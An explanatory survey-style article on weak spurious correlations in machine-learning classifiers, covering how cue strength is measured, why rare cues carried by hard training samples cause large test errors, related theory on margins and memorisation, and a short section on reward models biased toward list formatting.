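# Weak spurious signals: why samples that carry them are hard to detect, and why they still do harm

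## What does it mean for a spurious signal to be weaker than the core signal?

A classifier is a computer program that learns from labelled examples to assign an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of several classes. Training uses any pattern in the examples that helps reproduce the labels, whether the pattern belongs to the task or is an accident of how people collected the data. If most of the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a model can learn to answer "cow" whenever the background is green, and it will then misclassify a cow on a beach. Researchers call this kind of association between a class label and an irrelevant part of the input a spurious correlation.

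Most work on spurious signals concerns cues that dominate the training data. In that case, it often works to identify the training examples that contain the cue, then reweight or rebalance the data. A weak spurious signal is rare in the training data, or faint compared with the features that define the class. The examples that contain it are therefore hard to identify, but it can still cause large errors at test time. The definition of "weak" is not fully settled, and different authors have used the word for different measurements.

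### Training, features and groups

Almost all of this work starts from one training procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Take $n$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, and a loss $\ell$, a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. ERM picks the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

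The average training loss counts every example equally and does not depend on which part of the input the model used. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) conclude from this, in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, that a model will favour an irrelevant attribute whenever that attribute correlates strongly with the label and is relatively easy to learn.

Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, distinguish between core and spurious features of an input. The core feature represents the class and appears in every sample of it, so it fully predicts the label. The spurious feature, or cue, is irrelevant to the task and appears in only a fraction of the class's samples. A training sample that contains it is a carrier. These are working definitions; *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field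 still lacks a unified, formal definition of shortcut features (a near-synonym of spurious features). Part of the difficulty is that relevance to the task is a judgement about the world, which can't be made from the training set's statistics alone.

Mulchandani and Kim's main example is a gender classifier for CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with annotated attributes. In their training set, 10% of the men and none of the women wear eyeglasses. The glasses are the cue, and the men who wear them are the carriers. The problem arises at test time, when the model has to classify a woman with glasses.

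In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, the standard benchmark, by combining bird photographs from one collection with backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In about 95% of the training images, the background matches the bird, with waterbirds on water and landbirds on land.

Each combination of a class and a value of the spurious attribute is a group, and a group label is an annotation that gives a sample's group. Waterbirds has four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. The eyeglasses data also have four possible groups, but the training set contains no women with glasses.

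A second set of terms describes how a sample's cue relates to its label. A sample is bias-aligned if its cue agrees with its label and bias-conflicting if its cue points to another label. *Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) added a third category, bias-neutral, for samples with no such cue. This category would be empty in earlier benchmarks such as Waterbirds, where every bird has a background that points to a class, so every sample is aligned or conflicting. With equal numbers of men and women in the eyeglasses set, 5% of the samples are aligned (the men with glasses), none are conflicting, and 95% are neutral.

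### Measuring reliance on a cue

Average accuracy hides reliance on a cue, because a test set drawn like the training set rewards the same accident. The usual remedy is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

$$\text{WGA} = \min_{(y,a)} P(\hat y = y \mid \text{class } y, \text{ attribute } a)$$

Worst-group accuracy can be far below average accuracy. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues' ERM model scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. Mulchandani and Kim use "worst-group accuracy" a little more narrowly, for accuracy on test samples that contain the other class's cue. In the eyeglasses example, this is the accuracy on women with glasses.

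The number becomes hard to interpret when there are many classes. A model may do badly on a group because it relied on a misleading cue, or because it never learned the class properly, perhaps for lack of training data or capacity. Mulchandani and Kim encounter this problem in Hard ImageNet, a 15-class image dataset in which every class has associated cues and some classes share them. Skis and dog sleds, for example, both appear with snow, people, trees and hills. Suppose a model gets half of the dog sleds wrong. If it labels them all as skis, the snow is a likely cause. If its errors are spread across the other classes, it more likely hasn't learned the dog sled class well enough. The training set in this experiment has only 59 dog sleds.

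They therefore count only the errors that go where the cue points. For test samples of class $c_2$ that contain the cue of class $c_1$, the spurious misclassification rate is

$$\text{SM}(c_2 \to c_1) = P(\hat y = c_1 \mid \text{class } c_2, \text{ cue of } c_1 \text{ present})$$

With two classes, every error lands in the other class, so the rate is 100% minus the accuracy on that group. With fifteen, errors can land in any of the other fourteen classes, so the accuracy no longer determines the rate. The rate can include errors that the cue didn't cause, since a model might confuse sleds with skis even on bare ground. It is therefore most informative when compared with the rate for a model whose training data lacked the cue.

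### Three ways to be weak

A cue can be weak because few samples of the class contain it, as with the glasses. It can also be weak because it predicts the label poorly. If nearly as many women as men wore glasses, glasses would do little to help predict the label, however common they were. A third kind of weak cue is hard to extract from the input because it is small, noisy or complicated. These properties can vary separately, and much of the confusion over "strength" comes from using one word for all three.

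Mulchandani and Kim list three factors that make a feature easy to learn: the proportion of training samples that contain it, the area it occupies and whether it is at the centre, and the amount of noise in it. They do not list how reliably the feature predicts the class. This omission doesn't matter for the eyeglasses, which only men wear in the training data, or for their synthetic test, in which they draw a line through some images of a single class of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. But it means that their notion of strength is not interchangeable with those based on correlation with the label.

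*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) most clearly separates how predictive a feature is from how easy it is to extract. They generated data from two hidden features, a core feature and a spurious cue, and controlled each one's predictivity, meaning how often it agreed with the label. They separately controlled its availability, meaning how easily a model can extract it. They made a feature more available by scaling it up in the input, and less available by passing it through layers of a random nonlinear network. The core feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. When the cue was equally predictive but more available, models preferred the cue. When its advantage in availability was large enough, they preferred it even if it was less predictive.

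The result carried over to simple images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square, let the colour of each stand for one feature, and trained ResNet-18, a common image network. They set the availability ratio to four by adjusting the number of pixels each shape covered. The network favoured the larger shape even when its colour predicted the label less reliably. So a cue can strongly affect training even when it is weak evidence for the label. Hermann and colleagues argue that an earlier formal notion of feature strength confounds these two properties.

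Noise has a measure of its own. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, simulated core and spurious features as signals of equal size with different amounts of random variation, and defined the spurious-core information ratio

$$r_{s:c} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{core}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in that feature. A ratio above 1 means that the cue is the cleaner of the two signals. This is one of the few definitions under which "weaker than the core signal" has a literal meaning, namely a ratio below 1. They varied it together with the majority fraction, the share of training samples whose cue agrees with the label. Making the model larger hurt worst-group accuracy only when both numbers were high enough. When the fraction was exactly one half, the damage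 disappeared. Frequency and clarity thus worked together in these simulations, and neither could stand in for the other.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, put the combination into one inequality. They observe that earlier work has defined feature strength in various ways, and they decline to choose, writing $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ for the unknown strengths of the spurious and the core feature. If $\alpha$ is the fraction of training samples whose cue agrees with the label, then in their theoretical model training picks up the cue first when

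$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

At $\alpha = 0.95$, roughly the Waterbirds level, the bracket is 0.9, and the cue needs to be only about 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. Eyeglasses are harder to fit into this scheme because it has no place for neutral samples, but we can include them by treating "no glasses" as a cue for women. The men with glasses and all the women then count as agreeing, which makes 55% of the data. The bracket falls to 0.1, and the cue would have to be ten times as strong as the core feature to come first. This translation is rough, because Fazla and Hashemi have in mind data in which the cue agrees with the label for most samples of each class, but it shows how a cue that is very easy to see can count as weak once its frequency is taken into account.

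A cue's reliability and its availability cannot always be separated cleanly in real data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a cue's measured availability rose with its correlation with the true label. If reliability affects how available a cue is to a model during training, an experimenter who changes one has probably changed the other.

### Putting numbers on the eyeglasses

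The two most common measures of a spurious signal's strength are conditional probabilities. P(cue | class) is the share of a class's samples that contain the cue, and P(class | cue) is the share of samples with the cue that belong to the class. Suppose a dataset has 5,000 men and 5,000 women, and 500 of the men and none of the women wear glasses. Then P(glasses | man) is 0.1 and P(man | glasses) is 1. The signal looks weak by the first measure and strong by the second, so reporting only one of them is misleading.

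Kuang and colleagues object to both measures on another ground: neither takes account of how common the class is. If 95% of a dataset were men, 95% of the people with glasses would be men even if glasses had nothing to do with gender. Their own measure, bias magnitude, compares the distribution of classes among samples with a given feature value $a$ to the distribution in the whole dataset:

$$\rho^*_a = \text{KL}\big(P(y),\, P(y \mid a)\big) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid a)}$$

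KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. In the eyeglasses example, no woman wears glasses, so P(woman | glasses) is zero. This probability is in a denominator, which makes the magnitude infinite. If one of the 5,000 women wore glasses, the magnitude would drop to about 2.4. Because a single photograph can change it this much, the magnitude is a poor guide to rare cues.

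For their theoretical analysis Kuang and colleagues use a simpler version based on total variation distance, which behaves better here. For two classes it is the amount by which the cue raises the probability of its class:

$$\rho_a = P(\text{class} \mid a) - P(\text{class}), \qquad \rho_a^{\max} = 1 - P(\text{class})$$

Glasses raise the probability of "man" from 0.5 to 1, so the magnitude is 0.5, the maximum.

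Magnitude describes one feature value. To describe a dataset, Kuang and colleagues add bias prevalence, the share of samples that contain any feature value whose magnitude exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

$$\text{Prv} = \sum_{a:\, \rho_a > \theta} P(a)$$

The absence of glasses is also a feature value, so it has to be checked too. Of the 9,500 people without glasses, 5,000 (52.6%) are women. Not wearing glasses therefore raises the probability of "woman" by less than 0.03, well under a threshold of 0.1. Only wearing glasses counts as a spurious signal, and its prevalence is 5%.

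The table compares these figures with an idealised version of Waterbirds, which has classes of equal size and a background that matches the bird 95% of the time in each class. The last row gives the uncertainty about the class that remains once the attribute is known, an older measure that Kuang and colleagues also discuss. It ranges from 1 bit (no correlation) to 0 (perfect correlation).

| Measure | Eyeglasses, 10% of men | Idealised Waterbirds |
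|---|---|---|
| P(cue given class) | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| P(class given cue) | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Bias magnitude of the cue (total variation, maximum 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Bias magnitude of the attribute's other value | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Bias prevalence at a threshold of 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Remaining uncertainty about the class, in bits | 0.95 | 0.29 |

Glasses are a slightly more reliable sign of their class than the background is in Waterbirds, but they are a weak signal because they are rare. The last row doesn't show this reliability because it averages over everyone. The 95% of people without glasses outweigh the 5% for whom the cue is decisive, so the data look almost free of correlation. Kuang and colleagues therefore insist on measuring bias separately for each value of an attribute.

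### Real data against benchmarks

Bias prevalence in real datasets gives some idea of how common the eyeglasses pattern is outside a constructed example. Kuang and colleagues computed it for two datasets in which earlier research had found bias. In COCO, a large collection of photographs from the internet, skateboards are associated with men. In COMPAS, which holds the output of a commercial tool that rates how likely a convicted person is to reoffend, the risk level is associated with race. At a threshold of 0.1, the prevalence was 0.08 in COCO and 0.15 in COMPAS, compared with 1 in the existing debiasing benchmarks.

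COCO resembles the eyeglasses case, with a fairly informative cue that few samples contain. In COMPAS the magnitude is low as well.

Arithmetic gives a reason to expect low prevalence. If a two-valued cue is present in a share $s$ of the samples, the magnitude of its absence is $s/(1-s)$ times the magnitude of its presence. For the glasses, $s$ is 0.05, so a bare face carries one nineteenth as much information as glasses do. Kuang and colleagues prove two related results. Both values of an attribute can be strongly biased only if the attribute is about as frequent in the dataset as the class it goes with. Even when the frequencies match, the bias of the more common value shrinks towards zero as the split becomes more lopsided. Benchmark designers can arrange for matched and even frequencies, but there is little reason to expect them in real-world data.

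The mathematics is sound, but the empirical evidence is thin, covering one pair of attributes from each of two datasets. Kuang and colleagues' further plots are mixed. Two more real datasets, on income and credit, depart from the benchmark pattern, while CelebA follows it when heavy make-up is the class and gender is the cue. The same CelebA portraits therefore give a weak cue in the eyeglasses experiment and a strong one with other attributes. Prevalence depends on which class and cue are paired, so these measurements do not support the claim that "real-world bias" in general has low prevalence.

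### Weaker than what?

Rare cues were studied before 2025. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) describes experiments that add a small pattern to as few as one, three or five training images of one class, in datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. Mulchandani and Kim connected weak cues with the failure of detection. They introduced the name "unidentifiable" for settings where one cannot work out from a model's behaviour which samples carry the spurious cue, and they call other settings identifiable. Their account needs two caveats.

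When Mulchandani and Kim write in their abstract of settings where the spurious signal is "relatively weaker", they seem to mean weaker than in earlier benchmarks, not necessarily weaker than the core signal. In one of their unidentifiable test settings, built on CIFAR-10, the spurious cue is "only marginally greater" in strength than the core feature, so it is still the stronger of the two. In the slides for their conference talk, they characterise earlier work by a spurious signal far stronger than the core one, and give the example of a cue present in 97% of a class. A spurious signal that is weak by comparison may still be somewhat easier to learn than the core signal. They adjust the cue's strength through its size or frequency but report no figure that puts both signals on one scale, so "marginally greater" is their description rather than a measured difference.

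The second caution is that the reported figures for the eyeglasses data are inconsistent. The main text gives the share of men with glasses as 10% but also mentions a case with 50%. The appendix lists 2,500 men with glasses, 2,500 men without and 5,000 women without, which makes the share 50%. A third passage equates 10% of the carriers with 1% of the training set, which would make the share 20% if the classes are equal in size. Mulchandani and Kim may have run several versions, but the appendix describes only one.

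The discrepancy affects where the experiment falls on Kuang and colleagues' scale. When half of the men wear glasses, two thirds of the people without glasses are women, and the total-variation magnitude of a face without glasses rises from 0.03 to 0.17, above the threshold of 0.1. The absence of glasses then counts as a cue itself, the men without glasses change from neutral samples to conflicting ones, and the prevalence rises from 5% to 100%. The KL version of the magnitude is only about 0.06 for a face without glasses, which is below the threshold and leaves the prevalence at 25%. Mulchandani and Kim report that the samples with glasses were unidentifiable even when half of the men wore them, so the datasets with low prevalence in Kuang and colleagues' sense may not be the same as those with unidentifiable carriers.

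## Why does a weak spurious signal still do harm?

A cue that only 0.2% of the samples contain can do harm, even though learning it barely lowers the average loss that training minimizes. Mulchandani and Kim trained a network on data in which just 100 images contained a particular cue. When they added the cue to test images of another class, the network misclassified almost all of them. The outcome depended on how hard the 100 images they chose were to classify without the cue.

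### The same cue in easy and hard samples

They first trained ResNet20, a small image network, on ordinary CIFAR-10. After ten epochs (passes through the training data) they measured how badly the network fitted each image:

$$\text{difficulty}(x) = \lVert p(w,x) - y \rVert_2$$

Here $p(w,x)$ is the list of probabilities that the network with parameters $w$ assigns to the ten classes, and $y$ is a list with a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The score is 0 for a perfect prediction and about 1.41 for a confident wrong one. Mulchandani and Kim assume that CIFAR-10 contains no significant cues of its own, so they take the score as a measure of how hard an image's core feature is to learn.

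They then drew a vertical line through the middle of 100 images of one class (2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set). In one version of the dataset these were the 100 easiest images of the class, and in the other the 100 hardest. They trained a new network on each version and tested it on images of a second class, all of which had the same line.

When the line was on the easiest images, the spurious misclassification rate fell to almost zero by the end of training, even with a larger line. When it was on the hardest images, the rate reached nearly 100%. With the line on groups of 100 images at difficulties in between, the rate rose faster than linearly with difficulty.

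Both networks learned to rely on the line early. With easy carriers, the misclassification rate was high in the first half of training and low in the second. With hard carriers, it stayed the same or increased. The training schedule cut the learning rate tenfold at the halfway point, which may partly explain the timing of the drop. But both networks used the same schedule, so it can't explain why only one of them stopped relying on the line.

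Mulchandani and Kim repeated the test with text from MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They removed every sample that contained a negation word, then appended "never" to 100 of the 57,498 contradictions in a training set of 191,504 samples. The table gives the accuracy on test samples that end in "never" and belong to the other two classes.

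| Training data | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| No cue | 67.42% |
| "Never" in the 100 easiest contradictions | 55.22% |
| "Never" in the 100 hardest contradictions | 1.04% |

Random guessing among three classes would give about 33%, so a model that scores 1% has learned to answer "contradiction" when it encounters the word. In the middle row, 100 easy samples coincided with a loss of 12 points, which conflicts with Mulchandani and Kim's conclusion that samples with easy core features do not contribute to spurious correlations. They give one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss is chance. It would be safer to conclude that easy samples contribute far less than hard ones.

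### Leaving out some of the men with glasses

In these experiments, Mulchandani and Kim chose which samples would contain the cue. In the eyeglasses data, glasses appear in both easy and hard photographs of men, so they removed some of these photographs from training. Removing the hardest 10% of the men with glasses significantly improved accuracy on women with glasses, without a significant drop in overall accuracy. Removing the easiest ones brought no improvement, even when they removed 97% of all the men with glasses. If the dataset had 2,500 of these men, as the appendix states, the remaining 3% would be 75 photographs, and these were enough to keep accuracy on women with glasses from improving.

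The difficulty score reflects the core feature less cleanly here than in CIFAR-10, because the glasses also affect how well the network fits a photograph. Mulchandani and Kim argue that the glasses vary little between photographs, so the ranking among those with glasses mostly reflects the core feature. This seems reasonable for glasses, but the argument would be weaker for a cue that is obvious in some images and barely visible in others.

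### How a few samples can determine a cue's weight

A simple two-class model shows why hard carriers matter so much. Let the model compute a score $f$ from the core evidence $c$ and a cue $s$, which is 1 if the person wears glasses and 0 otherwise. The label $y$ is $+1$ for a man and $-1$ for a woman, and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the true label:

$$f = w_c\,c + w_s\,s, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-yf}}, \qquad \ell = -\ln p$$

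Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. A single sample changes the cue's weight $w_s$ in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_s} = (1-p)\,y\,s$$

Everyone with glasses in the training set is a man, so each of them directly raises $w_s$. For the other 95% of the dataset, $s$ is zero, so they have no direct effect on $w_s$ and do not counteract the increase.

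The size of each sample's contribution is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class. A man with glasses contributes 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99 and 0.7 when $p$ is 0.3, which is 70 times as much. One hundred such men at 0.3 therefore push the weight as strongly as 7,000 at 0.99.

Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 for 450 of 500 men with glasses and 0.3 for the other 50. The 450 easy samples contribute a total of 4.5 to the gradient on the cue's weight, and the 50 hard ones contribute 35. Removing the hard samples, a tenth of the group, therefore removes 89% of the group's contribution.

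This comparison alone does not explain the exclusion test. Removing the easiest 97% would leave 15 men, who contribute 10.5 in total, about a quarter of the original push. That should bring some improvement, but Mulchandani and Kim found none, probably because the comparison describes a single moment in training. A hard carrier keeps raising the weight until the model fits it well, so the final weight depends on how much weight it takes to fit the hard carriers as well as on how many there are.

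A probability of 0.3 corresponds to a score of about −0.85, and a probability of 0.99 to a score of about 4.6. If the core part of the model stays the same, the glasses have to add about 5.4 to the score to raise the hard man's probability from 0.3 to 0.99. The model then adds the same 5.4 to the score of everyone who wears glasses.

| Person with glasses | Score from the core feature | Score including glasses | Probability of "man" |
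|---|---|---|---|
| Easy man (training) | 4.6 | 10.0 | 0.01 below certainty, then almost 1 |
| Hard man (training) | −0.85 | 4.6 | 0.30, then 0.99 |
| Typical woman (test) | −4.6 | 0.85 | 0.01, then 0.70 |

Without the glasses' contribution, the model would classify the woman correctly with 99% confidence. But the weight needed to fit the men who are hard to classify is large enough to reverse this prediction. Although the cue is less useful than the core feature across the class as a whole, it is more useful on the hard samples that carry it, and these samples set its weight.

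The model also accounts for the early phase of training. At the start, every sample is near $p = 0.5$, so easy and hard carriers contribute equally to the cue weight. Once the model has learned the core feature, the easy carriers contribute almost nothing. The core weight keeps growing, but few samples still increase the cue weight. It slowly shrinks under weight decay, a penalty on large weights that Mulchandani and Kim used in training.

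### Why training uses the cue instead of something else

In this two-feature model, a single hard carrier would eventually cause the damage. This overstates the danger, because a real network can also fit a hard image by extracting the core feature more carefully or by memorising details that occur in no other image.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) explains why training a linear classifier may favour the cue even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. Given long enough training, gradient descent brings the classifier close to the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights (by Euclidean norm) that still classify every training sample correctly by at least a fixed margin. In a toy dataset with only four distinct points, one for each combination of animal and background, the max-margin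 classifier ignores the background.

Larger datasets behave differently. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the norm needed to separate the classes by the core feature grows with the number of training samples. They do not prove why, but suspect that larger samples include rarer and harder images. The classifier can then save on weights by using the cue for the samples that agree with it and the core feature for the few that don't. If $\lVert w_{\text{all}} \rVert$ is the norm needed to classify all the samples by the core feature and $\lVert w_{\min} \rVert$ the norm needed for the bias-conflicting minority alone, the saving depends on the ratio $r = \lVert w_{\min} \rVert / \lVert w_{\text{all}} \rVert$. They call the gap between the two norms a geometric skew, and prove that for a cue with values $+1$ and $-1$ its weight satisfies

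$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_s \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

At $r = 0.04$ the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the cue at test time changes a sample's score by at least 1.2, more than the margin of 1, so the classifier gets samples at the margin wrong. At $r = 0.8$ the weight is at most 0.25, and the same samples stay on the correct side.

The theorem does not directly cover the eyeglasses case. It assumes that every sample has a cue pointing to one class or the other, and that the cue is independent of the core feature within each class, whereas Mulchandani and Kim deliberately placed their line on hard or easy images. But the same reasoning applies. Using a line on the 100 easiest images does not reduce the weights the classifier needs, because the weights that fit harder images already fit these. If the line is on the 100 hardest images, the classifier can use it to fit them without the very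 large weights they would otherwise require.

Nagarajan and colleagues also describe a statistical skew, which arises because gradient descent stops before it reaches the max-margin solution. Early in training, all samples contribute about equally, so the cue's weight grows in proportion to how much more often the cue agrees with the label than disagrees. Later updates are small, so they take very long to remove this weight. To isolate the effect, they started with a balanced dataset and duplicated the bias-aligned images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change the max-margin solution, but the trained networks still relied more on the cue. For a cue in 0.2% of the samples, the initial growth should be small, so this effect probably matters less here than the geometric one.

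A model can also memorise the samples that the cue does not fit. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) simulated inputs made of a core feature, a cue and random noise that differs from sample to sample. The cue agreed with the label in 90% of the training samples, and they made it five times as large so that the model would learn it faster. Without the noise, the model learned the cue first but then had to learn the core feature to fit the other 10%, and it did well on new data. With the noise, it memorised the 10% instead and reached zero training loss without properly learning the core feature. They conclude that a spurious correlation leads to poor generalisation mainly when combined with memorisation.

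This conclusion comes from a strong cue and does not transfer unchanged to a rare one. In the eyeglasses data, no woman in the training set wears glasses, so the model can keep using the cue without memorising any exceptions. Memorisation is an alternative to the cue here, because the model could fit the hard men by memorising their individual photographs instead of using their glasses.

Which of the two wins depends on their cost. Bayat and colleagues' theorem requires the cue's scale $\gamma$ to be much larger than $\sigma_\epsilon\sqrt{d/m}$, where $m$ is the number of samples whose cue agrees with the label, $d$ the number of noise features and $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ the variance of each. A similar calculation works for rare cues. Suppose that $k$ hard carriers each need the same extra score, that the core weights are fixed, and that the carriers' noise patterns are nearly uncorrelated.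 The smallest weights that supply the extra score take the following share of it from the cue, and the rest from memorised noise:

$$\text{share from the cue} = \frac{k\gamma^2}{k\gamma^2 + d\sigma_\epsilon^2}$$

The model has to memorise each carrier's noise separately, whereas a single weight on the cue helps it fit all $k$ carriers. If $\gamma^2$ is one hundredth of $d\sigma_\epsilon^2$, a single hard carrier gets about 1% of its extra score from the cue, but with 100 hard carriers, each gets half. If the two quantities are equal, even a single carrier gets half. The formula depends on the number of hard carriers, not their share of the dataset, so adding samples without the cue does not dilute the effect. The formula describes an idealised linear model, but it suggests why carriers making up 0.2% of a dataset can be enough to do harm.

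### One to three examples

*Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* reports the lowest counts of carriers. It tested MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits), Fashion (small greyscale images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. It measured a spurious score, the share of test images for which adding the pattern raises the predicted probability of the target class by more than a threshold (0.1 for ten classes). With a strong random-noise pattern spread over the whole image, the score rose significantly when the number of carriers went from zero to three, in all six combinations of dataset and target class.

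The carriers in these experiments were random members of the class. One random carrier has a 10% chance of being in the hardest tenth, and three have a 27% chance of including at least one from that tenth, so hard carriers alone cannot explain a rise in all six cases. The size of the pattern probably explains much of the rise. Patterns spread over the whole image generally produced higher scores than small local ones, as expected from the formula above when $\gamma$ is large.

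The measure is also more sensitive than a count of errors, because a rise of 0.1 in the probability of the wrong class often leaves the prediction unchanged. Accuracy on test images with the pattern began to drop further only at around 10 to 100 carriers. Ten random carriers have a 65% chance of including at least one from the hardest tenth, and 100 include ten on average, so the errors themselves are easier to reconcile with Mulchandani and Kim's account. Accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed, so a standard test would have missed the problem.

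Artificial patterns might exaggerate the harm, so the same work also tested natural cues in NICO++, a photo dataset that labels each object and its context, such as autumn or water. The experiment removed one context from the training data, then put back a few images of it, all from one class. Ten such images, less than 0.02% of the training data, significantly increased wrong predictions of that class in five of nine trials. The other four trials showed no significant increase, so rare cues do not always cause measurable harm.

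In a mathematical model from the same work, based on linear regression, the result changes sharply as soon as any samples carry the cue, provided that the cue is large compared with the noise in that part of the input. If little else varies there, even a few such samples determine the weight.

Besides causing errors, a weak spurious signal can reveal which images a model was trained on. In an earlier case described in the work, one training photograph showed Tony Blair against a pink background, and the resulting classifier gave a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to any image with a pink background. An outsider could use this to infer that the photograph was in the training set. Memorising the background would have been harmless if pink backgrounds had never appeared again. The experiments confirmed that an attacker can more easily tell whether an image was in the training data when it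 is one of only a few that carry the spurious signal.

### Does the cue have to be easier to learn than the task?

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) argues that a bias in the data harms a model only if the cue is easier to learn than the target, which seems to contradict all this. The evidence comes from datasets with two attributes, either of which can be the target, with the other as the cue. In Colored MNIST, each digit mostly appears in its own colour. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, each kind of object mostly appears with its own kind of image distortion. About 99% of the training samples followed these pairings, and the attributes were uncorrelated in the test data.

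| Target | Cue | Accuracy after unbiased training | Accuracy after biased training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 96.41% | 50.34% |
| Colour | Digit | 100.0% | 99.97% |
| Object | Distortion | 80.00% | 22.72% |
| Distortion | Object | 99.62% | 98.34% |

The correlation between colour and digit shape is equally strong whichever one the model has to recognise, but it does serious damage only when the model has to recognise shape. Nam and colleagues call the correlation malignant in that case and benign when the model has to recognise colour. The difference arises, they argue, because colour is easier to learn than shape, so a model that has to recognise colours doesn't need to use the shapes.

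Part of the conflict comes from definitions. Nam and colleagues define a biased dataset as one where the cue leaves almost no uncertainty about the label. In the eyeglasses data with 10% of the men as carriers, almost all of that uncertainty remains, so the dataset wouldn't count as biased. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about cues this rare.

The injection experiments show that comparing the cue with the target over the whole dataset is not enough. Adding the same line to the same number of images of the same class led to almost no errors in one version and almost 100% in the other. The overall difficulty of the line and of the objects was the same in both versions, so it can't predict which version will produce the errors.

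Mulchandani and Kim's experiments do not show that a cue can do harm when it is harder to learn than the target. The line in CIFAR-10 is a very simple feature, and the network learned it in the first few epochs, even from the easy images. By that standard, the line was easier to learn than the objects, so Nam and colleagues would expect it to be harmful. It counts as hard to learn only if the definition includes rarity, as Mulchandani and Kim's does. In another of their experiments, random images contained the line. The spurious misclassification rate was 13.76% when they judged the line only marginally stronger than the core feature, compared with 58.0% for a much stronger line.

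The two positions are compatible if Nam and colleagues' rule is applied to individual samples, so that a cue does harm when it is easier to learn than the core feature on enough of the samples that contain it. This also fits their benign cases, because colour is easy to recognise in practically every image, which leaves no hard samples on which the digit would help. One could test this by blurring the colour in 100 images of a single colour class and giving all of them the same digit. If the rule holds for individual samples, the digit should become harmful even though colour remains easier to learn overall. Neither group ran such a test, so this reconciliation is plausible but unproven.

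### Are the hardest samples simply mislabelled?

A sample can be hard because it is unusual, unclear or mislabelled. A network that has learned to recognise cats will fit a cat labelled "dog" very badly, so the image will rank near the top for difficulty. Mulchandani and Kim do not report checking the labels of their hardest samples.

Wrong labels would make the effect stronger. If the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.01, the sample contributes 0.99 to the cue's weight, compared with 0.7 for the hard carrier at 0.3. Raising the probability to 0.99 also takes a larger increase in score, about 9.2 instead of 5.4. If such mislabelled images carry a line, the network learns that the line overrides clear evidence for another class, which is the error that the test measures. A woman with glasses mislabelled as a man would have the same effect in the eyeglasses data.

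Memorising a wrong label can be harmless. In a regression experiment with noisy target values, Bayat and colleagues found that a model can memorise the noise through details specific to each example and still predict well on new inputs. Those details do not recur, so the memorised errors do not affect other predictions. But a spurious signal such as a line, a word or a pair of glasses recurs across examples, so errors memorised through it can affect predictions on new inputs.

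Of these results, wrong labels could most easily explain the drop to 1.04% on MultiNLI. The 100 hardest MultiNLI contradictions are only 0.17% of their class, so mislabelled examples could make up the whole group if one label in 575 were wrong. The 100 hardest CIFAR-10 images are 2% of their class, so at least 2% of the labels would have to be wrong.

The results for the intermediate groups in CIFAR-10 are evidence against wrong labels being the only cause. If they were, and most of the wrongly labelled images were among the very hardest, reliance on the line should stay near zero until the last groups and then jump. Mulchandani and Kim instead describe an increase across the difficulty range. The increase is faster than linear, so wrong labels may still contribute among the hardest images. Repeating the experiment with hand-checked labels would separate the two causes.

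### Weak cues in reward models

Similar effects appear in reward models, which score a language model's answers. They are trained on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has chosen the better one. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how little data it takes to make such a model favour a format. They removed all pairs with lists from a preference dataset, then added a few in which the preferred answer had a list and the other was the same answer without it. They then tested the model on 200 pairs that also differed only in format, where an unbiased model should choose the list about half the time.

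| Added pairs that favour lists | Share of tests in which the model preferred the list |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% |

The first 0.14%, at most about 100 pairs, had the largest effect. But for bold text, the same share raised the preference only from 57.5% to 61.0%, which is within the range of chance for 200 tests. Raising the share to 0.70% brought the preference to 88.0%.

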